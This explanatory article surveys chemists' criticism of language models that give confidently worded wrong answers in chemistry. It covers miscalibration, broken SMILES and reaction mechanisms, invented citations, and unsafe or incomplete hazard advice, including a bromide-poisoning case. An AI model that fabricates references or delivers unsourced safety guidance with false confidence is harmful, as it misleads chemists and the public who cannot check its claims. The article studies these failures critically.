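# Chemists' skepticism about confident errors by language models in chemistry

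## Which chemists object to language models' answers, and why

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions in ordinary language. Large numbers of chemists began asking LLMs questions after OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022. Many of the answers were good, but others contained molecules that cannot exist, reactions that do not work or papers that nobody had written, and these read just as smoothly as the good ones. A wrong answer given in the same assured tone as a right one is called a confident error. Chemists have complained more about confident errors than about errors in general.

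People rely on tone to judge an answer, since a colleague who is guessing usually sounds unsure. Fraser Scott, in *AI can be useful in certain tasks*, an article for chemistry teachers, summarised a 2025 study in which chatbots often delivered wrong answers as authoritatively as right ones, so that learners could hardly tell them apart. The chatbots lacked calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right nine times in ten when it puts its confidence at 90%. A model can answer chemistry questions well and still be poorly calibrated. On ChemBench, a large set of chemistry questions, models outscored human chemists in every topic but gave unreliable estimates of their own performance, according to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*.

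Small errors also matter more in chemistry than in ordinary prose. Aspirin's IUPAC name, which chemists build from the molecule's structure by international rules, is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. In SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of characters, aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Dropping one character makes the line stand for a different molecule, or for none. A reaction mechanism, the step-by-step account of which bonds break and form as starting materials become products, is just as sensitive to small errors.

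Most of the best-known complaints date from 2023, before developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024 and before tool use spread. Hocky and White (2026) explain in *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years of language* that an LLM of the older kind builds each stretch of text on the text before it and cannot go back to correct itself. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Tool use means letting an LLM use databases, literature or chemistry software instead of relying on what it learned in training.

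### The senator and the computer scientist

In late March 2023 Chris Murphy, a US senator from Connecticut, brought the argument to the general public when he wrote on Twitter that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He added that nobody had programmed it to do so, and that it had decided to learn and then offered its knowledge to anyone who asked (reprinted in Gizmodo, 2023).

He seems to have got the idea second-hand. A source told The Daily Beast, for *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*, that it came from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. A transcript of their talk, *The Ai Dilemma*, supports this. Harris and Raskin said that models had suddenly taught themselves "research grade chemistry", that ChatGPT did it better than many programs built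 for the purpose, and that 100 million people could now find out how to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies. They were describing emergent abilities, which are skills that appear as models grow, without anyone having aimed for them.

AI researchers replied within hours. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Murphy that every sentence was incorrect. Chemists also replied, and Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything* reports that they found ChatGPT's chemistry "superficial and often wrong". Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Western New England University, wrote that ChatGPT "didn't learn chemistry – it learned how chemistry papers are written", a reply The Stack was still quoting a year later.

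Murphy defended himself by saying that critics were shaming policymakers over terminology and that his premise was right. But by then he had changed his premise to a warning that handing so many human functions to AI could end in disaster, which may be true whether or not ChatGPT can do chemistry.

Murphy's first tweet combined two claims, that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself chemistry and that it could do advanced chemistry. The first is false, because a text predictor doesn't decide what to learn. The second deserved more consideration than it got. Hocky and White had been trying chemistry problems on OpenAI's models since 2021, and they recall that Codex, which was tuned for writing computer code and not built for chemistry, gave mostly correct results on most problems if the user worded the query carefully. But Murphy exaggerated by calling the chemistry "advanced". A technologist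 at a pharmaceutical company, writing in Chemistry World's *Large language models can be powerful tools for chemistry*, found that the answers ChatGPT gave in that period showed little knowledge of chemical transformations beyond the early undergraduate level.

O'Neill's distinction is less clear than it sounds, because predicting the next line of a correct paper sometimes requires getting the chemistry right. But it still leads to a prediction that anyone can check. If a model has learned mainly how chemists write, it should sound like a chemist on every topic but be accurate only on topics the literature has covered many times.

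### Derek Lowe's two sets of doubts

Derek Lowe says conference organisers tend to invite him when they want an AI skeptic on a panel. He has worked on drug discovery for large pharmaceutical companies since 1989, according to *Derek Lowe*, a profile in the Royal Society of Chemistry's magazine, Chemistry World. He is now a director of chemical biology at Novartis, though he speaks only for himself. He is best known for his blog, In the Pipeline, but this account of his views draws instead on his Chemistry World columns and a September 2025 interview.

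In Chemistry World's *Large language models are great, but they don't speak to me*, Lowe acknowledges that he has a reputation as a skeptic and suspects that anyone who reads press releases to the end gets one. He calls all of the 2024 Nobel prizes for machine learning "well-deserved". The chemistry prize that year went to David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for designing proteins and predicting their structures by computer. In the interview, Cambridge Healthtech Institute's *PEGS-The Chain Episode 77* (2025), he says that he is not a skeptic, that he likes the technology, and that he sounds hostile only in comparison with the wilder hype. Some of his columns are welcoming. One, listed in his series *In the pipeline from Derek Lowe*, urges chemists to accept software's help with a literature too big for anyone to read.

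Lowe's doubts about machine learning in drug discovery stem from the data and have little to do with chatbots. In retrosynthesis, chemists work backwards from a molecule they want to starting materials they can buy. A program could in principle mine every published reaction and propose a route, but Lowe told his interviewer that the organic chemistry literature is too disorganised and biased, and that chemists may have to repeat a good deal of it under controlled conditions before machine learning can use it. He says much the same of the large two-headed molecules that bring a protein to the cell's disposal machinery. Small changes in the linker between the heads alter the effect in ways that nobody can yet predict, and there are too few solid measurements to train on.

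Lowe ranks the questions medicinal chemists face by difficulty. The easiest are which molecule to make next and how to make it. It is harder to know how potent and selective the compound needs to be, and harder still to know whether the team has picked the right protein to target. The hardest question is whether the team should be working on that disease at all. Lowe puts the failure rate in clinical trials at about 85% and blames much of it on wrong targets. He expects no help from AI with the hardest questions. That is also why he pushed back, as *Generative AI in Science* mentions, when Hassabis predicted in April 2025 that AI could help cure all diseases within ten years. Even so, in *Robots queuing up to fail*, a Chemistry World column against talk of a revolution in drug discovery, he declines to dismiss all such claims in advance.

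A flawlessly truthful chatbot would leave these doubts standing. It could not name the cause of Alzheimer's disease, because nobody knows it.

Lowe raised his other doubts when the interviewer, Christopher Bahl, who runs a protein-design company, suggested that an LLM might grow from a "precocious high schooler" into a world-class scientific adviser in five to ten years. Lowe could imagine that, but said he had so far seen only faster and more convincing "bullshit". He thinks people have learned over a long history to assume that anything that handles language is intelligent, and he repeats a remark that people who quarrel with chatbots are arguing with a vending machine. He exempts models trained on protein sequences, where the "words" are few and the grammar is tight.

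Lowe compares the problem to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book and therefore every truth, every plausible falsehood and a vast amount of gibberish. He says LLM developers have learned to filter out the gibberish, but not to separate convincing errors from correct answers. This describes confident errors well, but it applies to the models of September 2025. A few months later, Hocky and White reported that newer models give much more accurate solutions and that reasoning models address many of the old complaints about mathematics and logic.

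Lowe goes further and proposes a conservation law for knowledge, under which rearranging existing text can never produce anything new. This seems the weakest part of his case. A theorem follows from axioms that are already known, but proving it still adds to knowledge. White and his colleagues have also built an agent that combines an LLM with other tools, works on its own, and has made novel scientific discoveries. Lowe could correctly answer that such a system has more than existing text to work with, but then his law has little bearing on LLMs as chemists now use them.

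### The range of opinion among chemists

*Generative AI in Science* reports the results of an American Chemical Society survey of its members and contacts in autumn 2024. Only 16% felt that generative AI substantially improved their productivity, 25% used chat tools more than once a month, and 68% had ethical or legal concerns. The skepticism extended across age groups and through both industry and academia. Reasoning models were just arriving at the time, so the figures on use in particular are probably out of date.

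The argument had begun in the chemistry press before Murphy's tweet. Earlier in March 2023, the society's magazine, Chemical & Engineering News (C&EN), printed a letter from Payam Kelich and Mahesh Narayan of El Paso, who advised chemists to use ChatGPT as an earlier generation used the library and the *CRC Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*, a standard book of data. Chemjobber (2023), in *Uhhhhhhhhh*, reprinted the letter on his blog and disagreed. He had been put off by a story from the journalist Laura Howes. Someone had emailed her for an article she never wrote, because the AI had suggested it was hers. Chemjobber accepted that the *Handbook* must have errors too, but he was certain that ChatGPT's error rate was far higher than that of any text in a typical chemistry library.

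That is the right comparison, since no reference work is free of mistakes. But the *Handbook* also gives a traceable source for each statement, so a reader can check it, and a chatbot working from memory gives none. The comments under the post support this. One reader found ChatGPT excellent for short Python scripts, and another agreed about Python but said that its references were all wrong. A false reference goes unnoticed until someone looks it up, whereas a broken script often fails when someone runs it.

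Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a materials scientist at MIT, makes a narrower complaint about research papers. He told C&EN, in an interview summarised in MIT's *A guide to navigating AI chemistry hype* (2025), that papers based solely on data from models like ChatGPT "don't feel like science". He cited poor reproducibility, a lack of benchmarking and the need for real-world validation. A company can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time, which may prevent other groups from repeating the work. His objection would hold even if the answers were correct, and ordinary laboratory practice would address it.

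Evan Spotte-Smith of Carnegie Mellon University wants chemists to give up most uses of general-purpose models. Spotte-Smith's 2025 preprint, *Considering the Ethics of Large Machine Learning Models in the Chemical Sciences*, draws on six ideals of research from the US National Academies, including honesty and accountability, and on four professional codes for chemists and chemical engineers. The codes agree that chemists should protect people and the environment, credit ideas properly, speak accurately, guard safety and avoid practices such as plagiarism. Spotte-Smith treats these duties as rules that benefits cannot justify breaking, partly because chemistry's benefits tend to be spread thinly while its harms fall on particular communities.

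Spotte-Smith argues that general-purpose models fail on almost every count. They reproduce published text without attribution, their training and use consume a lot of energy and water, and their developers rely on unpaid authors and badly paid data workers. Instead of the usual word "hallucination", Spotte-Smith uses "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with no concern for whether it is true. Developers train models to produce likely text, and people often write things that are wrong, so a likely answer is never guaranteed to be accurate.

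The last step is sound but proves less than Spotte-Smith needs. Textbooks and senior colleagues come without a guarantee too, and a chemist wants to know how often a source is wrong and whether its mistakes are easy to spot. The rest of the case does not depend on accuracy, so fewer errors would not answer it. Spotte-Smith is much milder about models built for chemistry, such as those that predict protein structures, where the main remaining worry is energy use. Spotte-Smith proposes treating the models as chemists treated harmful solvents, by keeping them where nothing else will do, looking for substitutes, and no longer using LLMs to look up facts, write prose or generate code.

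Gabe Gomes, who is at the same university and helped build an LLM system that plans and runs laboratory reactions, takes nearly the opposite view. In Lauren Smith's *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research* (2025), he says people wrongly imagine that using an LLM in research is like consulting an oracle. He believes the models can transform the field if adopted thoughtfully. Marissa Weichman told Princeton Chemistry, for a collection of its chemists' views, that she expects a useful tool but sees a lot of hype and, so far, not much of a tool for discovery.

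Chemistry World has published most of these views. When GPT-4 was new, its article *Interpreting the impact of AI large language models on chemistry* weighed the excitement against absurd mistakes and noted that LLMs struggled to identify simple structures. The pharmaceutical technologist was more hopeful, despite arguing at length with ChatGPT over whether a screw is chiral and finding that it had credited them with a *Nature* paper in an unfamiliar field. The same article reports that ChatGPT suggested good conditions for one well-known reaction but then offered much the same conditions for most others, so the first answer had been partly luck. The writer recommended confining a model to a trusted collection of documents and having it supply sources that a chemist can check. More recently, Chemistry World's *LLMs could rewrite how AIs predict reactions and plan syntheses* quoted chemists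 who welcomed Chemma, an LLM built for those tasks, but warned against coming to depend on such models "unthinkingly".

Hocky and White are among the chemists more favourable to LLMs. White has a competing interest as head of science at FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops LLM tools for research, and as a shareholder in three companies that automate parts of scientific discovery. They answer the common complaint that LLMs are bad at particular tasks by arguing that a model need not do arithmetic if it can write code that does. But when they graded their 2021 predictions, they judged that their warning that generated code may not work properly was still correct, and they leave it to scientists to devise the checks. They gave only partial credit to their prediction that LLMs would make chemists better programmers because, they say, most people copy and paste the output without much thought.

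## Wrong structures, reactions and mechanisms

Molecules are three-dimensional, but a text predictor has to handle them as lines of characters, and changing one character can change the molecule. For example, `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` is L-alanine, the form of the amino acid alanine that proteins contain. Removing one @ sign gives `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O`, which is D-alanine, a mirror image of L-alanine with the same atoms and bonds.

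The `@` signs show how the central carbon's neighbours are arranged when viewed from the atom written just before it, which here is nitrogen. Two signs mean that the other neighbours (the hydrogen, the methyl group and the acid group, in that order) run clockwise, and one sign means that they run anticlockwise. A chemist who starts from the methyl group instead writes L-alanine as `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`, with a single sign. So a model has to keep track of the order of the neighbours and can't just learn that one sign means D-alanine. If it gets the order wrong, the result is still a valid SMILES string.

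Rings are also difficult, because neighboring atoms in a molecule can be far apart in its SMILES string. In the string for aspirin, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, the two 1s mark carbons that are bonded to each other but have four other carbons between them in the text. Text prediction also has no built-in check on the number of bonds, so a model can give a carbon atom a fifth bond.

These structural details matter outside chemistry. Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) notes that rearranging a few bonds turns glucose into fructose, which the body processes differently, and that the mirror image of the sedative thalidomide causes birth defects.

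### Early tests by chemists

Chemists began publishing tests of ChatGPT at about the time of Senator Murphy's tweet. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Chemistry?*, Castro Nascimento and Pimentel (2023) gave it five simple tasks from different branches of chemistry. Five tasks can expose a type of mistake but are too few to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI has long since replaced the model.

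A screw is chiral, meaning it differs from its mirror image, because the mirror image of a right-handed thread is left-handed. ChatGPT disputed this with the pharmaceutical technologist because it treated chirality as a property only of molecules. Chemistry World reports that GPT-4 immediately answered yes when the technologist got access to it and asked again. However, a model can define chirality correctly and still put the wrong number of @ signs, which mark handedness, in the SMILES string for alanine.

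Pat Walters tested Claude on structures in *Silly Things Large Language Models Do With Molecules* (Practical Cheminformatics, October 2024). He gave it 37 small molecules that had been starting points for drug projects and asked for 100 variations on each. Software could not read about 20% of the results. Claude had tried to add groups such as "CF3" and "CH3" the way chemists write them on paper. In SMILES, a 3 marks one end of a bond that closes a ring, so a lone 3 leaves the ring open, and an H has to go inside square brackets.

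Walters says many of the readable strings came from "string manipulation masquerading as chemistry". Claude replaced the fluorine at the end of a string with other halogens, or replaced a methyl group in parentheses with something else. In one case it kept lengthening the same carbon chain. Most of the changes were at a single position, which is of little use to a drug chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule matter. Claude sometimes did better. For one molecule, it moved a nitrogen atom around a ring, as a medicinal chemist might, but it also proposed ring systems that are missing from ChEMBL, a large database of compounds, and are probably unstable. Walters admits that his sample was small and that his own biases affected his judgement.

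He also tried a standard homework question, which asks how many distinct signals a molecule's hydrogen atoms give in an NMR spectrum. Hydrogens in equivalent positions share a signal. Phenol has six hydrogens in four kinds of position, and ChatGPT correctly answered four, citing a web page about phenol's spectrum. In 4-chlorophenol, a chlorine atom replaces one hydrogen, so the correct answer is three signals from five hydrogens. ChatGPT answered five signals from six hydrogens, again citing the page about phenol, in an explanation that had the same form as the correct one and was just as confidently worded.

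OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, while Walters was finishing the post. It got 4-chlorophenol right but still produced plenty of silly molecules.

Walters concludes that general-purpose LLMs don't understand chemistry, and he recommends programs built for chemistry instead. But some of those programs also work by predicting the next character of a SMILES string. They produce mostly reasonable structures, probably because they were trained on millions of real molecules rather than on the internet. So text prediction can produce good structures if the training text is suitable.

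General-purpose models have also become much better at writing readable structures. *oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025; updated 2026), a test of reaction mechanisms, found that software could read 99.2% of the structures that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. The models were much worse at getting the mechanisms right.

### How a mechanism goes wrong

Chemists describe mechanisms in stock phrases, which are easy to imitate. For example, when hydroxide breaks down an ester, such as a fat in soap-making, the textbook description is that hydroxide attacks the carbonyl carbon to form a tetrahedral intermediate. For a simple ester, ethyl acetate (`CC(=O)OCC`), the intermediate is `CC([O-])(O)OCC`. It has a negative charge, which came from the hydroxide, and its central carbon has four single bonds because the double bond to oxygen has become a single bond.

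A model could write the textbook sentence and then give the intermediate as `CC(=O)(O)OCC`. This keeps the double bond, so the carbon has five bonds and chemistry software will reject the string. Or the model could write `CC(O)(O)OCC`. Software will accept this because every atom has a normal number of bonds, but the structure is missing the charge and has an extra hydrogen. Someone who reads only the prose will miss either error.

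Joonyoung Joung, who worked on the problem at MIT, explains that an LLM treats atoms as tokens, the units of text it predicts, and nothing forces it to end a reaction with the atoms it started with. It may therefore add or delete some, which he calls "kind of like alchemy" in MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions* (2025). Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) built a program called FlowER that treats a reaction as a movement of electrons. It keeps a table of every bond and every unshared pair of electrons, and it can move electrons around the table but can't create or destroy them. Charge therefore can't vanish, though the electrons may still go to the wrong place.

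Xu and Zhang had models write out the mechanisms of 196 reactions, mostly from textbooks, and gave full credit for a step only if both the type of step and the resulting structure were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 47.6 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored 42.6. On the hardest reactions, they scored 32.6 and 25.3. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had helped extract the reference mechanisms from the sources, and experts had to correct 189 of the 196.

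Xu and Zhang also sorted Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. Invalid or inconsistent structures accounted for 35.4% of them, including 7.3% in which the charges or the number of bonds were wrong. Another 20.8% came from skipping critical steps, and mechanisms of more than five steps often lacked intermediates or rearrangements. Models did better on common steps such as substitution and addition than on rearrangements and radical reactions. One would expect this from Brian O'Neill's remark about ChatGPT, but rearrangements are harder for students too, so the pattern could partly reflect how difficult the reactions are.

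Even a model that rarely made mistakes would often get long mechanisms wrong. If a mechanism has eight independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. About a third of such mechanisms would therefore contain an error, even though most of the steps in them would be right.

Current models score far below 95% on difficult problems. Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, tested models on 319 problems from a Japanese workbook whose hardest section comes from research laboratories. In one test, they gave each model a correct intermediate and asked for the next one. In another, they gave it only the starting materials and conditions and asked for everything that followed.

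| Model | Next step, basic problems | Whole mechanism, basic problems | Next step, research problems | Whole mechanism, research problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.8% | 22.3% | 32.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 34.5% | 10.0% | 17.7% | 0.9% |
| FlowER | 19.7% | 5.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% |

FlowER came last of these three even though it never loses an atom. Its creators acknowledge that its training data lacked certain metals and some kinds of catalytic reaction, so it may have ranked last because it was trained on too little chemistry.

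The basic problems have about three scored intermediates each. If Gemini's errors were independent, with a 50% success rate on single steps it would get about one whole mechanism in eight right, but it got more than one in five. The comparison is rough because the single-step test divides reactions into smaller steps, but it suggests that errors cluster in the harder problems, so multiplying single-step success rates can make a model look worse than it is. Dang and colleagues note that the strict scoring may also give too little credit for plausible mechanisms that differ from the workbook's.

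Some of the errors were objective, though. In one problem, acid adds a proton to a molecule so that it can then lose another group. GPT-5's mechanism stopped after the proton was added, so it could not explain the product even if every statement in it was correct.

### Right answers with unsound explanations

In September 2025, a developer was building a tutoring site where students could work through US chemistry Olympiad problems with an AI. Claude Sonnet 4 got about 5% of the answers wrong, but about 30% of its explanations were unsound, according to Modern Descartes' *Startup update 20* (2025). Even if every wrong answer came with an unsound explanation, so did about a quarter of the right answers.

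Claude would score 95% if an examiner marked only its final answers, and 70% if the examiner marked its explanations. The 95% may be good enough for someone who needs only the answer, but a student needs the explanation, and so does a chemist who wants to apply the same reasoning to a new molecule. High scores on other sets of chemistry questions may also overstate how often the explanations are right if examiners mark only the final answers.

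The percentages are one person's estimates, and the developer has a business reason to find fault with free chatbots. About half the errors came from misread images, such as mistaking a burette for a condenser, so the results would probably be better for problems in plain text. But the developer also found reasoning errors in this and other models. Claude Opus 4.1 had to judge the change in entropy when buckyballs, molecules of 60 carbon atoms, turn into graphite. It counted the symbols in the equation correctly, but took them to mean that one particle became 60 separate ones, and concluded that entropy rose a lot. The atoms in graphite form sheets, each usually containing far more than 60 atoms, so the number of particles falls.

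The developer thought many chemistry majors and even PhDs would make similar mistakes. He or she spent about four hours correcting the solutions to each exam.

Dang and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that a right answer doesn't guarantee a right explanation. When they gave Gemini 3 Pro the final product as well as the starting materials, its score on the basic problems doubled to 44.9%, but it still failed to match the workbook's mechanism more than half the time. Xu and Zhang also show a model reaching the correct result through implausible steps.

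### Models trained on reactions

One way to address these failures is to train LLMs on reaction mechanisms. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, on 3,650 worked examples. Each example set out how the electrons move, then the charge and number of bonds on the reacting atoms, and finally the new structure. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a score for each attempt.

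After the training, the model got the whole mechanism right on 8.3% of the basic problems, up from 6.9%, a gain of about one problem out of 78. Its score fell from 3.8% to 2.8% on the graduate-level problems and from 0.9% to zero on the research problems. The training had a much clearer effect on 500 reactions from FlowER's data that the team had held back. The share of readable structures rose from 28.7% to 88.6%, and the share of correct steps rose from zero to 21.5%. The training seems to have taught the model to write structures properly and handle familiar steps, but not to solve unfamiliar problems.

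The method could also encourage confident errors. Another model wrote the explanations after seeing the full answer, under instructions to write as if it were predicting and to avoid phrases that revealed it had the answer. The scoring gave 1 point for a correct structure, 0.1 for a wrong one that software could read, and nothing for a missing step, so a readable guess scored higher than an omission. That is a reasonable way to teach a model to attempt every step, but it doesn't reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know.

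Xu and Zhang found an easier remedy, which was to show models three worked mechanisms for similar reactions before asking the question. Nearly all the models improved, while three random mechanisms helped only slightly. A chemist who has good examples can therefore get a better answer, but those who most need help may not know which examples to choose.

*Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Chemma, a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. When it was given a product and asked for the starting materials one step back, its first suggestion matched the recorded reaction 72.2% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the best earlier model of a similar type. A suggestion that doesn't match isn't necessarily wrong, since chemists can often make a molecule in several ways.

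Zhang and colleagues also used Chemma in the laboratory, on a new example of the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common way of joining two carbon fragments. Chemma suggested conditions, chemists ran the reaction, and the team used the results to retrain it. They found a suitable ligand and solvent within 15 runs and obtained the product in 67% yield. A wrong suggestion wasted one experiment, and the chemists could tell from the yield that it was wrong, however plausible it had seemed. Chemists lose that protection if they accept suggestions without running them, which is a good reason for the warning in Chemistry World against unthinking dependence.

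The best evidence from chemists' own judgements concerns RetroChimera, which is a specialised model for planning syntheses and not a chatbot. *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (Maziarz, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the model. It combines a program that edits the target molecule according to known reaction patterns with one that writes out the starting materials character by character, as an LLM would. RetroChimera ranks a suggestion more highly if both programs make it. In one case the character-by-character program proposed a chemically implausible molecule by changing the type of one ring. The editing program had no pattern that allowed the change, so the suggestion moved down the list.

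Nine organic chemists with PhDs then made 599 comparisons between suggestions without knowing their source. When RetroChimera's first choice differed from the reaction in the database, the chemists preferred RetroChimera's about 64% of the time. Maziarz and colleagues had included some deliberately poor suggestions to check that the chemists were paying attention, and the chemists rejected over 93% of them. *Nature* has since published the work. Mahale (2026) reports in *Issue #040* of a newsletter on chemical computing that blinded studies also found lower hallucination rates.

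This partly answers Derek Lowe's complaint that the chemical literature is too disorganised for machine learning. Some of the recorded reactions had errors, such as the wrong mirror-image form, and RetroChimera proposed what the chemists would have expected instead. But the chemists judged the reactions on paper, so their preferences don't show what yields the reactions would give. Maziarz and colleagues say that such models still hallucinate, especially on molecules unlike those in their training data. They also point out that a single wrong step invalidates a whole synthesis.

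General-purpose models are now attempting whole syntheses too. Kamber (2026), in *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*, asked three Claude models to plan routes to four complex molecules that university laboratories had made or were still making. The models could run chemistry software but had no access to the literature. Kamber works for Anthropic, but the three professors whose groups had worked on the molecules judged the routes, without knowing which model had written which. Timothy Newhouse of Yale rated the routes to his two molecules at the level of a first-year graduate student. One of the twelve routes was for the wrong molecule, and in two of the three professors' tests the models kept to well-established reactions. But some of the steps the professors doubted were ones the models had already listed as most likely to fail.

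## Wrong hazard information and invented references

A chemist can spot a carbon atom with five bonds by looking at the structure, but can't spot a wrong boiling point or an invented citation just by reading it. Toluene boils at about 110.6°C, but 116.0°C would look just as plausible to someone who didn't know the correct value. To check claims like these, a reader needs a traceable source.

An LLM that answers from memory can't trace a fact to its source, because training fits the model to a huge amount of text without recording which page each fact came from. The most likely continuation is usually correct if the text covers a topic well, but the model still produces a likely continuation if it doesn't, such as a typical respirator filter or article title. A reader can't tell from the answer whether the model recalled it or made it up. Asking the model how sure it is may not help, because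 models' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy.

### Safety specialists try ChatGPT

Ralph Stuart, an industrial hygienist, tried ChatGPT on chemical safety questions about two weeks after its release. On 13 December 2022 he wrote to the email list of the American Chemical Society's Division of Chemical Health and Safety, in a discussion preserved as ILPI's *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety* (2022). ChatGPT's answers to general questions had impressed him, but it did not indicate where its information came from. He asked whether anyone had found kinds of questions it got wrong.

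Rob Toreki, whose company sells laboratory safety supplies, replied the same day. He had asked ChatGPT how to add water to acid and got the correct answer, which is to add acid to water and never the reverse. ChatGPT then described a safety shower as having a big tank of water on top, which Toreki called the first hint of inaccurate information. He thought the lack of sources was "the biggest danger", followed by the risk that people would post AI-written laboratory procedures that later models would be trained on.

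Toreki soon got a worse answer, which he reports in a second message in the ILPI archive. He asked how to do a flame test with methanol, and ChatGPT gave instructions that he expected to lead to "eventual disaster", with warnings that "smack of SDS boilerplate". An SDS, or safety data sheet, is a supplier's document on a chemical's hazards. ChatGPT correctly warned that methanol is flammable and that people handling it should wear safety glasses, but these warnings would apply to almost any flammable liquid and did not explain what made these instructions dangerous. When Toreki asked about the Rainbow Experiment, a classroom demonstration with burning methanol that has injured students, ChatGPT described it as a way of making a hologram with a laser.

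Another member noticed an omission in ChatGPT's answer about DMSO, a common solvent that passes through the skin. People can taste DMSO shortly after touching it, but ChatGPT connected its garlic-like taste with swallowing it. When Stuart regenerated the answer, the new version included absorption through the skin but left out the earlier warning about inhaling DMSO. Both versions looked complete, so someone who read only one would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

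Stuart still thought that a well-informed chatbot could help people at the bench put their questions into language they shared with safety professionals, who would then apply their own judgement. He did not expect a professional risk assessment from one. Using a chatbot to word questions is sensible as long as the chemist goes on to ask the safety officer, who can correct a badly framed question before anyone acts on it.

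Members of the list discussed the subject again in May 2023. Craig Merlic, who directs the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, asked a chatbot about a hazardous mixture and received suitable warnings. Merlic (2023) concluded that "on this single test, AI seems promising". Stuart (2023), in *What we know − and don't know − about what caused UD's lab evacuation*, replied that he had tried 10 or 15 scenarios. Some of the answers were just as good, but in other cases he had to ask several times before ChatGPT retracted a wrong first answer, which a user who did not already doubt the answer would not do.

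Other chemists got mostly good answers. Bloom (2023), who used to work in drug discovery, graded 12 of ChatGPT's answers in *A Chemist Chats with ChatGPT. How Does it Do?*, written for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. He gave ten of them an A or A+. ChatGPT correctly said that potassium is an essential nutrient but that nobody should eat the metal. It also warned accurately about dimethylmercury, an extremely toxic liquid that passes through latex gloves. Bloom thought the warning might have been taken from his own writing, but ChatGPT gave no source, so he could not be sure.

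The only F was for a trick question about how many isomers, or different structures, have the formula C₄H₁₄. There are none, because four carbon atoms can hold at most ten hydrogens. ChatGPT answered that there were two, butane and isobutane, which are both C₄H₁₀. This is the answer to a common textbook question that looks almost the same.

Funranium Labs' *Phil vs. LLMs*, written by a laboratory safety trainer, raises concerns about that kind of mistake. Water is the usual response to a fire, but it can make things much worse if the burning material reacts with water. A model that has learned the usual response will be right nearly every time, but its rare mistakes could kill someone. The trainer argues that safety data sheets tend to leave information out, while LLMs tend to make it up. A data sheet might not mention which respirator to use, whereas ChatGPT will name a typical filter that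 may be the wrong one. He says an LLM can only produce an answer that is "MSDS shaped" (MSDS is an older name for a safety data sheet).

He is right that a wrong filter is worse than no filter, because a gap in a data sheet at least prompts a reader to look elsewhere. But the DMSO answer shows that LLMs also err by leaving information out. He warned that a laboratory will blow up because of LLM advice, though he did not cite an accident where this had happened.

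### The bromide poisoning

The best-known case of harm involved a man who was not a chemist. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for his health, but the advice he found was always to cut down on sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

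Chloride and bromide ions have the same charge and behave alike in many reactions, so one can sometimes replace the other in cleaning. The doctors thought ChatGPT's information was probably about such a use. In the body, though, bromide builds up and interferes with neurons. Many medicines once contained it, and bromism, the resulting poisoning, may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. The hospital's chloride test could not properly distinguish the two ions and gave a falsely high chloride reading.

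The man's blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

The evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker than the evidence about the bromide. The doctors never saw the chat log, so they don't know exactly what ChatGPT told the man. Judging by the dates, he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When the doctors asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. ChatGPT mentioned that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This shows that ChatGPT could have given the man similar information, but not that it recommended bromide as food. The doctors' question, as they describe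 it, did not mention diet, and a chemist might have given the same answer.

If the man's conversation was similar, ChatGPT's statements may all have been true, and he may have applied a fact about cleaning to food. A link to a page about cleaning products might have alerted him, which is why sources matter even for true statements.

Some later accounts go further than the case report, such as Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), which states that AI recommended the substitution. But its author, the psychiatrist Sharon Packer, notes that bromism long predates chatbots. She once helped treat a man who had poisoned himself by taking six or seven bottles a day of Bromo-Seltzer, a stomach remedy. She also notes that the man in the case report distilled his own water, a habit that would make a psychiatrist ask about earlier paranoia.

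The case report came out on 5 August 2025, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. In response, OpenAI referred the reporter to its terms of use, which tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information. This is good advice, but users will find it hard to follow when an answer doesn't include a source.

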